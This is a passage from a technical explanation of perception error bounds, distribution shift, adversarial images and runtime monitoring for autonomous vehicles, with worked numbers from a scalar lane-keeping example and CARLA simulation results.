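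Miao and colleagues tested the correction on cruise control in the CARLA simulator, with three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception all 54 combinations were safe. With the real perception modules only the nine in clear weather were, and the correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. The success rate depended heavily on the controller:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction |
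|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

On test data, the set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. Miao and colleagues found that the set had missed the true state at some point in each of the 12 remaining failures, so the theorem did not apply. All three controllers used the same correction module, but only one was safe every time. Presumably misses do more harm with some controllers, or some controllers visit states where misses are more common.

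The correction cost little time. In the 33 recovered cases, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

### When the observation map changes

All these results concern the environments that the engineer sampled. Suppose someone has proved that |e(x)| ≤ ε for every state x with the observation map q, and that snow then replaces q with another map q′. The new error is

e′(x) = p(q′(x)) − C x = e(x) + p(q′(x)) − p(q(x))

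The proof limits e(x) but not the difference between the last two terms. Let y be any output of the perception map p, and let z be an image that p maps to y. If q′(x) = z, the new error is y − C x, however small ε was. No training image, slope bound or calibration score obtained with q rules this out. The smallest bound that holds for every q′ is the distance from the true value to the furthest output that p can produce, which an engineer could calculate without any camera images.

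A bound still holds after the change only with a further assumption about q′. If the new image differs little from the old one, as with pixel noise, the perception map's Lipschitz constant limits the extra error. A coat of snow changes most of the pixels, so this limit is too large to be useful.

Even a mild change in lighting can matter. In the example of the black and white wall, the perception map is exact, so every bound on its error is zero. Suppose each row has 400 pixels, half of them white when the vehicle is in the middle of the lane. If the light drops by 10%, the row's total brightness at that position falls by 20, and the map places the vehicle 37.5 cm too far left. With K = 1.2 and a command of 0, the vehicle settles 51 cm to the right of the middle.

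An engineer can add the light level to the variables that the data must cover, as Li, Yang and colleagues do. Each added variable increases the amount of data needed, and the list is never complete, because seasons change the trees, road crews repaint the lines, and lorries park in new places. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees make sense only while the sampling distribution stays the same in operation, and they call for methods that detect changes in that distribution.

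An attack on the sensor is the worst case of the same formula. An attacker can search for the one image that causes the largest error, which ordinary weather would rarely produce. Astorga and colleagues note that a contract makes the goal of this search precise: find an image whose estimate violates the contract. Testers can run the same search to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

### Checks during operation

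Nobody can list all the changes in advance, so the vehicle needs ways to notice them while it is moving. One warning signal is coverage, the weight of nearby training images, which drops sharply in thick fog because no stored image resembles the current one. Coverage is less reliable in the dimmed-wall example. The dimmed image differs from a training image at the same position only as much as it would after a 3.75 cm sideways shift, but the perception error is ten times larger. With a bandwidth that spans 10 cm, coverage falls by about 60%, which could equally be due to sparse data. It doesn't drop at all when an attacker replays stored images to the camera, while a new billboard may trigger an alarm without affecting the estimate.

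Comparing the camera with a second sensor requires no stored images. If the perception error should be at most 0.1 and the second sensor's error at most 0.3, a disagreement of more than 0.4 proves that one of the bounds is wrong, but not which one. If the second sensor is within its limit, perception errors of up to 0.7 can go unnoticed. Two cameras in the same fog may also give the same wrong position.

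The dynamics provide a comparison without extra hardware. In the scalar system, the difference between the new output and the value predicted from the previous one is

p(k+1) − (1.2 p(k) + u(k)) = e(k+1) − 1.2 e(k)

If no error exceeds 0.1, the difference between the output and the prediction is at most 0.22. A sudden drop in the light, which shifts the estimate by 0.375 at once, sets off the alarm. If the same drop takes ten steps, the difference stays below the threshold. The check also misses any constant error up to 1.1. It never detects a camera frozen on an image of the middle of the lane, because the output and the prediction both stay at 0.

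A monitor can also be based on the task instead of an error bound. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives, without analysing the network, the weakest assumption about perception under which the rest of the system is safe, and uses it to check the network's outputs in operation. In the scalar system, a monitor with access only to the outputs would have to be very strict to guarantee safety. If the vehicle starts within 0.1 of the middle and the outputs are all 0, the vehicle could be outside the lane after 13 steps, so the monitor has to raise an alarm by then even if the vehicle is centred.

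Brief errors need not trigger an alarm. *RTAMT* (2025), which describes a tool for monitoring robots, gives a rule that requires the error to fall back below its limit within a set time. The scalar system shows how to choose that time. If perception fails and the controller does nothing, the vehicle stays in the lane for six steps from an offset of 0.3, but for only one step from an offset of 0.8. Checking the rule requires the true error, so it suits simulations and vehicles with an accurate reference sensor.

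When conditions have changed permanently, an engineer can recalibrate by measuring new errors and computing a new statistical bound from them. This too requires accurate positions and takes time. Suppose the old bound fails on 1% of images in dry weather and 5% in rain. An alarm that goes off after four failures in 100 independent images would detect the rain 74% of the time and give a false alarm in just under 2% of dry periods. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so the delay is longer than 100 frames, and a brief shower could end before the alarm goes off.

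An alarm helps only if the vehicle has something safe to do next. A car can slow down and stop. The aircraft studied by Li, Yang and colleagues has to abandon the landing and fly a missed approach, which they describe as expensive. In the scalar system, a fallback controller with K = 1.2 that uses the second sensor keeps the vehicle within 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 of the middle, provided the switch comes before the vehicle has left the lane. The camera would have kept it within 0.12, so a false alarm triples the bound. At ten images a second, a check that raises a false alarm once in 1,000 images does so every 100 seconds.
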